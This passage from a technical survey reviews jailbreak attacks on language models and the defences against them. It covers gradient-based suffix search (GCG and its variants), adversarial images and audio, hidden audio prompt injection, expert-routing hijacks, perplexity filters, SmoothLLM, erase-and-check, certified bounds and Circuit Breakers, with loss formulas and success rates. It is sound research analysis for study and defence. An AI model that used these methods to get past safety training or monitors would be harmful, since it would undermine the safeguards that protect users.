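Text has the same gap between what a search optimises and what the model accepts. GCG avoids it by testing only real tokens, but this limits it to changing one token per step. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) let the search move away from real tokens and then gradually forced it back to them.

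Some attacks replace each suffix token with a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, one for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can change all 20 positions at once. But the attacker has to submit actual tokens, and if they keep only the highest-weighted token at each position when the search ends, the loss rises sharply. The embedding-shortcut images failed in a similar way once Chameleon's tokenizer was restored.

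The remedy is to limit how many tokens each mixture may contain, and to tighten the limit as the attack gets closer to its goal. After every step, the method counts the tokens m of the target reply that the model would still get wrong, and sets the limit to

S = eᵐ.

It keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales those it kept. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. With two it is 7.4, and with none it is 1, so each position holds a single real token. When S isn't a whole number, some positions round it up and the others round it down. At S = 2.7, 14 of the 20 positions may keep three tokens and the other six may keep two.

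The search runs from several random starting points, and the most efficient version finishes with 100 steps of GCG if the search hasn't succeeded. On 520 AdvBench requests, this version jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat 96.5% of the time with two-thirds of GCG's maximum computation, compared with 53.8% for GCG under the same judge.

Hu and colleagues also tried fixed limits on the number of tokens per position. A limit of one worked on 29.0% of requests with Llama-2. A limit of three worked on none, although it worked on 98.5% with the weaker Vicuna. The gradual version without the GCG stage worked on 96.2%. The discreteness of text was therefore an obstacle to poorly scheduled searches, but a better schedule removed most of it without extra computation.

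### Newer tokenizers for images and sound

Later image tokenizers have not proved sturdier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested three recent ones, TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok, with attacks that changed each pixel only slightly. Their simplest method never differentiates the lookup. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions,

maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖² subject to |δ| ≤ ε,

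where x is the image, δ the change, ε the budget and hᵢ the vector for token i before quantization. A large enough push carries the vectors into other cells, and the tokens change with them. The attacker needs the encoder but not the language model behind it.

To attack the whole system, they used a straight-through estimator, which amounts to BPDA with a slope of 1. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 reduced UniTok's average accuracy on three image classification sets from 84.1% to 0%. A language model that used UniTok for its vision fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about pictures. The researchers also made this model caption harmless photographs with insults and fraudulent requests for money, but they give only examples and no success rate. None of these tests measures how often an image gets the model to answer a harmful request.

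Adversarial training of the encoder raised UniTok's accuracy under the 2/255 attack from 0% to 65.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 77.8%. The codebook did not change during training, so the improvement came from the encoder, whose vectors moved less under attack, and not from the discrete step.

Attacks on discrete audio tokenizers have produced actual jailbreaks. SpeechGPT, an early voice model, encodes short frames of speech as vectors and assigns each to the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres, which serve as its audio tokens. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) attacked it in two stages. They first searched for a sequence of audio tokens that made the model comply, ignoring how to produce it as sound. Then they adjusted a recording until each frame's vector lay close to the required centre and away from the others. This second stage needs a gradient only for the encoder, which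 is differentiable. The attack obtained harmful answers to 60.3% of 520 spoken requests, compared with 5.3% for the unaltered recordings and 17.0% for GCG suffixes read aloud by a speech synthesiser.

In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) chose adversarial tokens without using the model's gradients. They appended random audio tokens to a spoken request, tried replacements at each position, and kept whichever gave the lowest loss. They then turned the tokens into sound, adding noise until the tokenizer converted the recording into the chosen tokens. The attack succeeded on an average of 89% of requests across six categories, compared with 23% for the plain spoken requests. The test had only ten questions per category, and the attacker still needed to see loss values, which an ordinary user can't. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on a missing gradient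 as a defence.

The widest comparison concerns prompt injection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, hid instructions in recordings that a user might ask a model to transcribe or analyse. Of their 13 models, nine passed sound to the language model as continuous vectors, three used discrete tokens and one combined both. For the discrete steps they replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with random sampling that favours near entries. With dₖ for the distance to entry k, gₖ for random noise and τ for a temperature, entry k gets the weight

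wₖ = exp((−dₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((−dⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

As in BPDA, only the backward pass uses these smooth weights, which corrects the mismatch in the Chameleon attack. In tests without tools, the method induced the intended behaviour more than 90% of the time on average, on both discrete and continuous models.

SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates between 15% and 42% depending on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, since the other two discrete models have more than 16,300. This is plausible, because with fewer tokens each one covers a wider range of sounds, so more small changes leave the token the same, as with coarse rounding of the MNIST digits. However, they didn't test the explanation by varying the vocabulary of one model. A coarse tokenizer would mainly hinder an attacker whose changes must be inaudible. A jailbreaker is the user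 and can play any noise, which is how Ma and colleagues reached 89% on the same model.

### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models contain a discrete choice in many of their layers. Each of these layers has a set of small networks called experts and a router that selects which ones process each token. The router computes a probability for every expert, G(x) = softmax(Wx), and only the K experts with the highest probabilities run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of 128. This saves computation, but the backward pass then shows only how the chosen experts affect the reply. It gives no information about the effect of the others, even an expert ranked just below the top K.

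Xu and Belguith (2026), in *RouteHijack*, argue that this is why GCG often does badly on such models. Their own attack makes the router's choice its target. They ran 600 harmful requests through each model, once with a refusal attached and once with a harmful answer, and recorded which experts were more active in each case. They then searched for a suffix that minimises

L = 3·P₁ + max(0, 0.3 − P₂) + R.

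P₁ is the probability the router gives to the refusal experts at the last token of the prompt, and P₂ is the probability it gives to the experts linked with harmful answers, both averaged over the relevant layers. R penalises refusal words in the first five tokens of the reply. The router computes these probabilities before it selects experts, so they have ordinary gradients. The rest of the search follows GCG.

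The table gives success rates on 313 harmful requests. Each attack used one shared suffix per model.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | No attack | GCG | RouteHijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 14.6% | 32.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4.2% | 21.1% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% |
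| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 64 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |
| Average | | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% |

The GCG column is weak evidence that routing obstructs a search. DeepSeek-MoE has the same kind of hard cut as the others, yet GCG succeeded on it 78.6% of the time. The comparison includes no model without routing. GCG also seems to have had a small budget, since the paper describes 500 steps with 128 candidates each, a quarter of the usual number of forward passes. Xu and Belguith also mention that some models began with the affirmative opening and then refused, a cause of failure that has nothing to do with gradients.

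If a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model handle much of the refusing, an attacker can avoid a refusal by steering tokens away from them, so the routing creates a weakness that a model without experts may not have. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights, since suffixes optimised on one model raised the average success rate on five related models from 27.7% to 61.2%.

### Low-bit weights

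Developers often compress a model by storing each weight as a 4-bit integer instead of a 16-bit number. If only the weights are rounded, the rounding doesn't block the gradients that GCG uses. Those gradients measure how the loss responds to the input, and the weights are constants in that calculation because they were rounded once, before the model received a prompt. The programs that run such models quickly usually can't compute gradients, but that is a limitation of the software.

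In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) therefore needed no approximation to compute gradients for a 4-bit Qwen3-4B. They copied its rounded weights back into 16-bit format, checked that every value was identical, and ran the backward pass on the copy. They used the gradients to search for a suffix that would jailbreak the 4-bit model while the original model still refused. The search took three hours on four A100 processors.

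On 426 requests not used in the search, the suffix raised the 4-bit model's rate of harmful compliance only from 44.1% to 46.2%, according to a trained judge. When compliance was measured by the absence of stock refusal phrases, it rose from 46.2% to 80.1%. The gradient had evidently worked, since the suffix produced the affirmative openings that the loss rewarded, but few of the additional replies contained anything harmful. The search was also partly optimizing to keep the original model's refusals intact, so the small rise is weak evidence of what an attack on the 4-bit model alone could achieve.

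Compression had a larger effect than the suffix. On the same requests without any attack, the original model complied 35.9% of the time and the 4-bit version 44.1%. Agnihotri and colleagues tested the attack on a single model and give no confidence intervals, but on these figures rounding the weights made the model refuse less often, and the only obstacle it created for an attacker's search was a software limitation.

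## Randomly altering or erasing parts of the prompt

Other defences leave the model unchanged and work on the user's message. A suffix produced by GCG usually reads as gibberish, stops working after a few changes, and sits at the end of an otherwise ordinary request. In 2023 researchers built a defence on each of these features. Perplexity filtering checks for gibberish, SmoothLLM makes random changes, and erase-and-check removes text from the end.

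### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity filter blocks every prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of one in a thousand on (geometric) average. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed such a filter in 2023, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000.

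Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch with high perplexity. If 80 fluent tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 2,000, the whole prompt scores only about 50. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and uses the highest score. The scores can come from the protected model or from a separate one, and *LatentBreak* (2025) notes that models differ in how well they pick out a suspicious stretch.

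An attacker who knows about the filter can add log perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried this with different weights on the added term. At a weight of 0.1, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and any larger weight stopped the jailbreaks from working. The windowed filter therefore looked hard to evade in 2023.

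Neither version detects harmful text that reads well. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter that Google tested worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, mathematics and web addresses also have high perplexity, so a strict threshold blocks legitimate users. Repetition is another way past the filter, because a language model confidently predicts text that it has just processed. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), repeating the malicious text inside a document lowered its perplexity to 14.4, below the average for clean documents.

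### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against undefended Vicuna and about half the time against undefended Llama-2. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. The defence builds on this result by applying such changes to every prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it begins.

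1. It makes N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy it alters q% of the characters at random. It can swap characters for random ones, insert extra ones, or overwrite one continuous patch.
3. The model replies to every copy.
4. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the rest.

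Suppose each altered copy independently resists the attack with probability α. With the majority rule, the probability that the whole system resists is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies the sum starts at five, because a tie counts as resisting. If α is 0.8, the vote resists with probability 0.994. At 0.5 the figure is 0.623, and at 0.2 it is 0.033. Voting therefore amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do, and it makes matters worse when a single copy usually fails.

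The guarantee concerns α, and it needs an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of mₛ, swapping M characters gives

α = Σ C(mₛ, i) · C(m − mₛ, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and mₛ.

This is the probability that at least k of the M swaps land in the suffix, ignoring the rare swap that puts the same character back. The Llama-2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defence swaps 16 characters. If eight changes are enough to break the suffix, α is about 0.79 and ten copies resist with probability 0.99. If breaking it takes 17 changes, 16 swaps can't do it, so α is zero and the defence gives no protection.

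The formula does not predict how unstable a suffix will be, and the attacker chooses the suffix. The bound therefore holds only for suffixes that happen to be unstable, not for all suffixes of a given length.

The defence did well against the attacks of its time. With more than six copies and random swaps, it kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2. Even two copies reduced the rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama-2. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose.

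The defence multiplies the computation needed for every reply by N, although ten or twenty runs take far less than the 256,000 forward passes of a GCG search. It also worsens performance on harmless prompts. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters altered, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Random character changes have no gradient, so the researchers optimised suffixes on a differentiable stand-in that blurred tokens. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for the undefended model. In work on image classifiers, such a result usually meant the stand-in was poor.

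### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence whose guarantee doesn't depend on how fragile a suffix is. It needs a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt as harmful or safe.

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The defence erases the last token and the filter checks what remains. This repeats until the defence has erased d tokens.
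3. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

The proof is short. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. Once the defence has erased as many tokens as the suffix contains, the remaining text is exactly P, and the filter flags it. This holds whatever the suffix contains, even if the attacker knows every weight in the system. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, the defence therefore detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without a suffix.

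This is a certificate in the full sense, provided that the filter recognises the plain request and the attacker only adds tokens, at most d of them, without changing the request itself. The first condition can be checked on the plain requests alone, so Kumar and colleagues could compute the certified detection rate without running any attack. The rate was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on similar requests. Both figures are for plainly worded requests from one collection.

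The defence must also let harmless prompts through, and every extra check could raise a false alarm. At d = 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%.

Attackers can also put their tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The defence must then check the prompt with every possible block erased if the tokens were inserted together, or with every possible combination erased if they were scattered. For a 30-token prompt and up to six added tokens, it needs 7 checks for a suffix, 166 for a block and 768,212 for scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for scattered tokens when erasing up to six, even with the small classifier, compared with 0.3 seconds when erasing up to two.

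They also built faster versions without a guarantee. One repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the remaining text look most harmful. GCG suffixes of 12 tokens reduced the plain classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero, and nine rounds of erasing brought it back above 94%. However, the suffixes came from an attack on the classifier alone, so this result doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who also targets the erasing procedure.

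### An attack on the complete defence

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether any successful suffix exists, however hard it is to find. An attack can prove that one exists but not that none does, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. The share of prompts on which an attack fails is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound, and Chen and colleagues worked on both bounds.

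Their attack, I²-GCG, uses GCG's basic loop of testing single-token swaps and keeping the best, but without the gradient. It measures the loss of the complete system, including the defence, and ensures that the tokens it optimises are exactly those the model will receive. It starts each search from the suffix it found for the previous request.

The table gives the percentage of 50 AdvBench requests that each system still refused when the attacker could add 20 tokens. In-context defence adds examples of refusals to the prompt, the self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and prompt adversarial tuning adds defensive text optimised against attacks. Random replacement and random masking alter each token with probability 0.25, and a separate model then repairs the text.

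| Defence | Random? | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In-context defence | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning | No | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Random replacement | Yes | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking | Yes | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Yes | 62% | 68% | 64% |

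The judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, which can make an attack look more successful than it is. Even so, the attack did much better when it took the defence into account. Robustness with the perplexity filter was 98%, 70% and 100% when the attack optimised its suffixes against the undefended models, but fell to 0% in all three cases when the search included the filter.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time, using Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter. Each figure is an attack success rate on the same 50 requests.

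| Version of the attack | Three random seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, up to 500 steps | 98%, 100%, 100% | 99.3% |
| Complete, 100 steps | 90%, 88%, 86% | 88.0% |
| Gradients restored, 100 steps | 42%, 82%, 4% | 42.7% |
| Same starting suffix every time, 100 steps | 46%, 32%, 30% | 36.0% |
| Tokens not matched, 100 steps | 16%, 4%, 8% | 9.3% |
| Filter left out of the search, 100 steps | 2%, 0%, 22% | 8.0% |

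Restoring the gradients cut the attack's success rate from 88.0% to 42.7%, so ignoring gradients worked better against a step that had no useful gradient. This is probably because the gradient favours tokens that would jailbreak the model but that the filter rejects, which fills the shortlist with bad candidates. The size of the effect is uncertain because one seed with gradients reached 82% and another 4%, and the comparison covers only one model and one defence.

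### What a proof covers, and what lies beyond it

The figures of 62% to 88% for the random defences are harder to interpret. Randomness makes the measured loss of every candidate suffix noisy, so the search may discard good suffixes and keep ones that scored well by chance. Attackers could average out this noise with expectation over transformation, the method that defeated random image defences, but averaging ten draws per candidate would raise a full search from 256,000 evaluations to 2.56 million.

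Chen and colleagues regard these figures as loose upper bounds. They argue that a 20-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a question about why the act is dangerous, so a detector should classify it differently. This shows that a detector can't be robust to every suffix, but an attacker gains nothing from a suffix that makes the request harmless. The record of random image defences better supports their view.

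For the lower bound they certified a smoothed detector. A language model looks at many randomly altered copies of a prompt and labels each one as harmful or not, and the detector's score is the average label. The argument is simplest for masking. Suppose the defence masks each token with probability β, and the attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability βᵈ the masks happen to cover all d replacements, and the copy is then identical to one made from the original prompt. Only the remaining copies can differ, so

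score after the attack ≥ score before − (1 − βᵈ).

The certified radius is the largest d for which the score must stay above the alarm threshold. Chen and colleagues' calculation for random replacement is longer but uses the same comparison. Both bounds hold whatever the detector outputs for the copies that differ.

They certified two settings. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, a GPT-4o detector with random replacement had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. In the suffix setting, they left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, added padding after the request, and applied the random changes to everything else. A Llama-3-8B detector then had an average certified radius of 6.41 replacements among those tokens. This setting also used more noise, and at the first setting's noise level the detector's radius was 3.72.

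Both results depend on a very low threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which means a prompt is flagged if the detector judges about one in 22,000 of its altered copies harmful. With β = 0.1 and a detector that flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed score is 0.0001 after four replacements, just above the threshold, and 0.00001 after five, which is below it. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero in the configurations that Chen and colleagues checked. They used a million altered copies per prompt to establish the radii. A chatbot that applied the same rule would need tens of thousands of detector runs per message to expect even one flagged copy when the score is at the threshold.

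A much larger radius may not be desirable. Replacing "forge" with "renew" turns a request about forging a passport into an innocent one, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that the AdvBench requests keep their harmful meaning through an average of 2.12 arbitrary replacements, so the certified radius of 2.02 is close to the maximum for such short texts. When they repeated each request five times, that estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius rose only to 6.62.

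The proofs cover about two token replacements in one setting and six in the other, while the attack had 20 tokens to work with and failed on most prompts. Nobody knows how many working suffixes exist between those limits. The results also describe different systems, since the attack figures measure a chatbot's refusals and the radii apply to a detector. Neither radius covers inserted or deleted tokens.

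### Fluent jailbreaks and shorter suffixes

Many jailbreaks hide the request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. The harmful meaning runs through the whole text, so there is no odd suffix to detect, disturb or erase. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited six defences against 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources. They tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records. The attacks were non-adaptive, so the audit can show that a defence fails against an attacker who makes no effort to beat it, but not that a defence is safe.

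With no defence, four of the models refused every single-message prompt, so the averages depend mostly on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table also includes two defences not yet described. Self-denoised smoothing masks some words and has the model fill them in, while semantic smoothing paraphrases the prompt. Both then take a vote.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
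|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

The perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, because these prompts are as fluent as ordinary text. Erase-and-check gave the same average success rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Its theorem applies to a recognisable request followed by a suffix. If the request is spread through a story, erasing any amount of text from the end won't leave a recognisable request.

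None of these defences helped consistently, which is a safer conclusion than Pratap and colleagues' claim that defences sometimes make models less safe. They point to Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, and random spelling errors might indeed weaken a borderline refusal. But the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 also rose, from 0% to 11%, under erase-and-check, which can only block prompts. Some of these changes must therefore come from differences between runs, and a 14-point rise on 100 prompts is weak evidence of harm.

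The audit tested the sixth defence, a monitor that rereads the conversation after each message, on requests that the attacker had split over four messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of those. It wrongly flagged 15.1% of the others. The monitor therefore detected jailbreaks poorly, but it is unclear whether it prevented any, because the audit gives no success rate for the same conversations without it.

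Optimised suffixes have also changed since 2023. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces GCG's fixed affirmative opening with replies sampled from the model under attack. It picks the most harmful and relevant reply as its target, optimises a suffix towards it, then samples again. It lengthens the suffix only when progress stalls. By default it uses the optimiser from COLD-Attack, an earlier method designed for fluent suffixes. The attack succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests tested with each of 40 open models, using 7.34 suffix tokens on average. The success score measured much the same qualities the attack used to choose its targets, which may have inflated the result. On the four models used for comparison, the strongest earlier methods averaged 53.2% under the same score.

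Short suffixes affect the defences differently. A seven-token suffix is well within erase-and-check's limit of 20, so the guarantee applies in full if the request before it is plain enough for the filter to catch. If a suffix of about 35 characters follows a request of the usual length, SmoothLLM alters only about three of the suffix's characters when it changes 10% of the prompt, compared with nine in the earlier example. Unless the suffix stops working after about three changes, most copies will still contain a working attack.

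### Newer certificates and what they assume

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked SmoothLLM's assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna. They generated attacks with GCG and PAIR, altered more and more characters, and found that success faded gradually without reaching zero. For GCG on Llama-2 with random swaps, the success rate after k changes was roughly

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

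They therefore replaced k-instability with a weaker condition, under which a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. Multiplying the earlier formula for α by 1 − ε then gives a lower bound. In their example, an operator accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, each copy has at least about a 0.93 probability of resisting. Ten copies easily meet the operator's target of 95%.

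This fits the data better than a sharp cut-off, but the guarantee now depends on measurements of particular attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive random changes would be looking for suffixes with a larger ε, and the certificate would no longer apply.

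Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of the user's message many times and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also train the model to recognise harmful requests from the fragments that remain. Their proof of robustness covers an attacker who has full access to the model but can only replace tokens in the message, not change the surrounding template. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

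Their proof doesn't support that figure. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the attacker's tokens. The attack can lower the winning side's share of the vote by 1 − ρ and raise the other side's by the same amount, so the original margin must exceed 2 − 2ρ. The theorem as printed requires only that it exceed 1 − 2ρ. If the defence keeps 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token, and the margin would have to exceed 1.4. No vote can have a margin above 1, so this setting certifies no replacements.

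The corrected condition allows a positive radius only if the defence hides more than half of the message. If the defence keeps 10% of a long message, it can certify at most six replacements, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 68.3% when the defence kept 90% of the tokens.

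## Models altered so that suffix search stalls

GCG works because an affirmative opening usually leads to a harmful answer. Developers can retrain a model so that this opening no longer leads to one. The model stays differentiable and the search may still find a suffix that produces the opening, but the rest of the reply is useless to the attacker.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also worked on GCG, introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that harmful replies are easier to collect than jailbreak prompts, which vary endlessly, so they trained the model on the replies.

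Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Circuit Breakers changes the representations of harmful text. It trains the model on two sets of examples. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful replies without the requests that led to them, because a request would trigger the model's existing refusals. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, proper refusals.

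Let r₀ be a representation in the original model and r the same representation in the model under training. At step t of T, with x from the circuit-breaker set and y from the retain set, the loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x))) + α(t/2T) · ‖r₀(y) − r(y)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representation of a harmful reply until it is at right angles to the original, and the max stops it there. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. Its weight starts at zero and ends equal to that of the first term.

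Zou and colleagues applied this loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The later layers then can't turn the altered representations into a coherent harmful answer, and the output often breaks down into stuttering or gibberish. When the researchers wrote the first words of a harmful answer themselves, the representations changed sharply during those words, before the model had generated anything. A suffix that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is" therefore helps the attacker very little.

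The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own judge model. Mistral's adversarial training used GCG attacks.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers | Mistral-7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
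| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Attacker sets input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

Adversarial training protected slightly better than Circuit Breakers against GCG, the attack used in training, but much worse against the other attacks. Circuit Breakers also reduced ability only slightly, with Llama-3's score on a conversation test falling from 8.05 to 8.00. The model's refusal rate on requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

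The method also seemed to work for images. Rando and colleagues applied it to Chameleon, a model that turns pictures into tokens, using only text examples, and then optimised new attacks against the defended model. The success rate fell from between 64% and 71% to 0.0% for images made with the one-hot shortcut, 3.8% for those made with the embedding shortcut and 10.0% for GCG. Under GCG, the defended model refused only 37.5% of the requests, so about half of its replies were neither refusals nor counted as harmful. Many of these were probably gibberish, since the researchers didn't count a reply with more than 15 special characters as a jailbreak.

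All these Chameleon attacks still tried to make the model begin with an affirmative response. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues dropped that target and instead used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write jailbreaks. Their attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers.

### Masked gradients or narrow robustness

In the original evaluation, an attack that set the input embeddings directly succeeded on only 9.6% of requests with Llama-3. That figure should have raised suspicion, because such an attack can use vectors of any size, including ones that correspond to no token. In image classifiers, the failure of an unlimited attack like this was one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

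*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the attack with a less sensitive optimiser and started it from an English instruction instead of a row of x's. Success rose to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. Sampling 20 replies during each attack, and counting a request as broken if any reply was harmful, raised success to 100% on both. Part of that last increase comes from the more lenient scoring. The same procedure also broke three models without the defence every time. Because only someone who runs a model can set its embeddings, the result matters for open models but is weak evidence about a chatbot behind a company's interface.

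When the search started from the row of x's, the model produced the target opening and then continued with more x's. The gradient had worked, and the attack had reached its goal of producing that opening, but the model gave no harmful answer.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed the goal. They give an example from Gemma, an open Google model without Circuit Breakers, in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% and the model still finished the reply harmlessly. Their attack instead maximises the expected harmfulness of the whole reply, as scored by a judge model. It collects up to four replies y₁, y₂, … to the current prompt and estimates the gradient as

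Σᵢ (R(yᵢ) − R̄ᵢ) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | prompt),

where R is the judge's score and R̄ᵢ is the average score of the other replies. Replies that are more harmful than the rest become more likely, and the others less likely. The replies include the usual affirmative opening, the model's most likely reply, a random one and, once the search has found one, a harmful one.

Apart from the new goal, the search was GCG with its usual budget. On 200 HarmBench requests, the new goal raised success from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 2% to 23% on the same model with Circuit Breakers. Success against Circuit Breakers reached 50% when the search started from harmful replies that the undefended model had given, but this was measured only on requests where the attack on the undefended model had worked. The abstract's "2% to 50%" therefore compares different sets of requests. The attack also optimised against the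 same judge that scored the results, which may have inflated them.

The gradient of GCG's loss pointed correctly towards the target opening, but that opening no longer predicted a jailbreak, so this doesn't look like the gradient masking that a rounding layer causes. The choice of goal mattered more than the gradient in tests on Llama-3 without the defence, where even random token swaps did better than standard GCG when the search chose among them by harmfulness.

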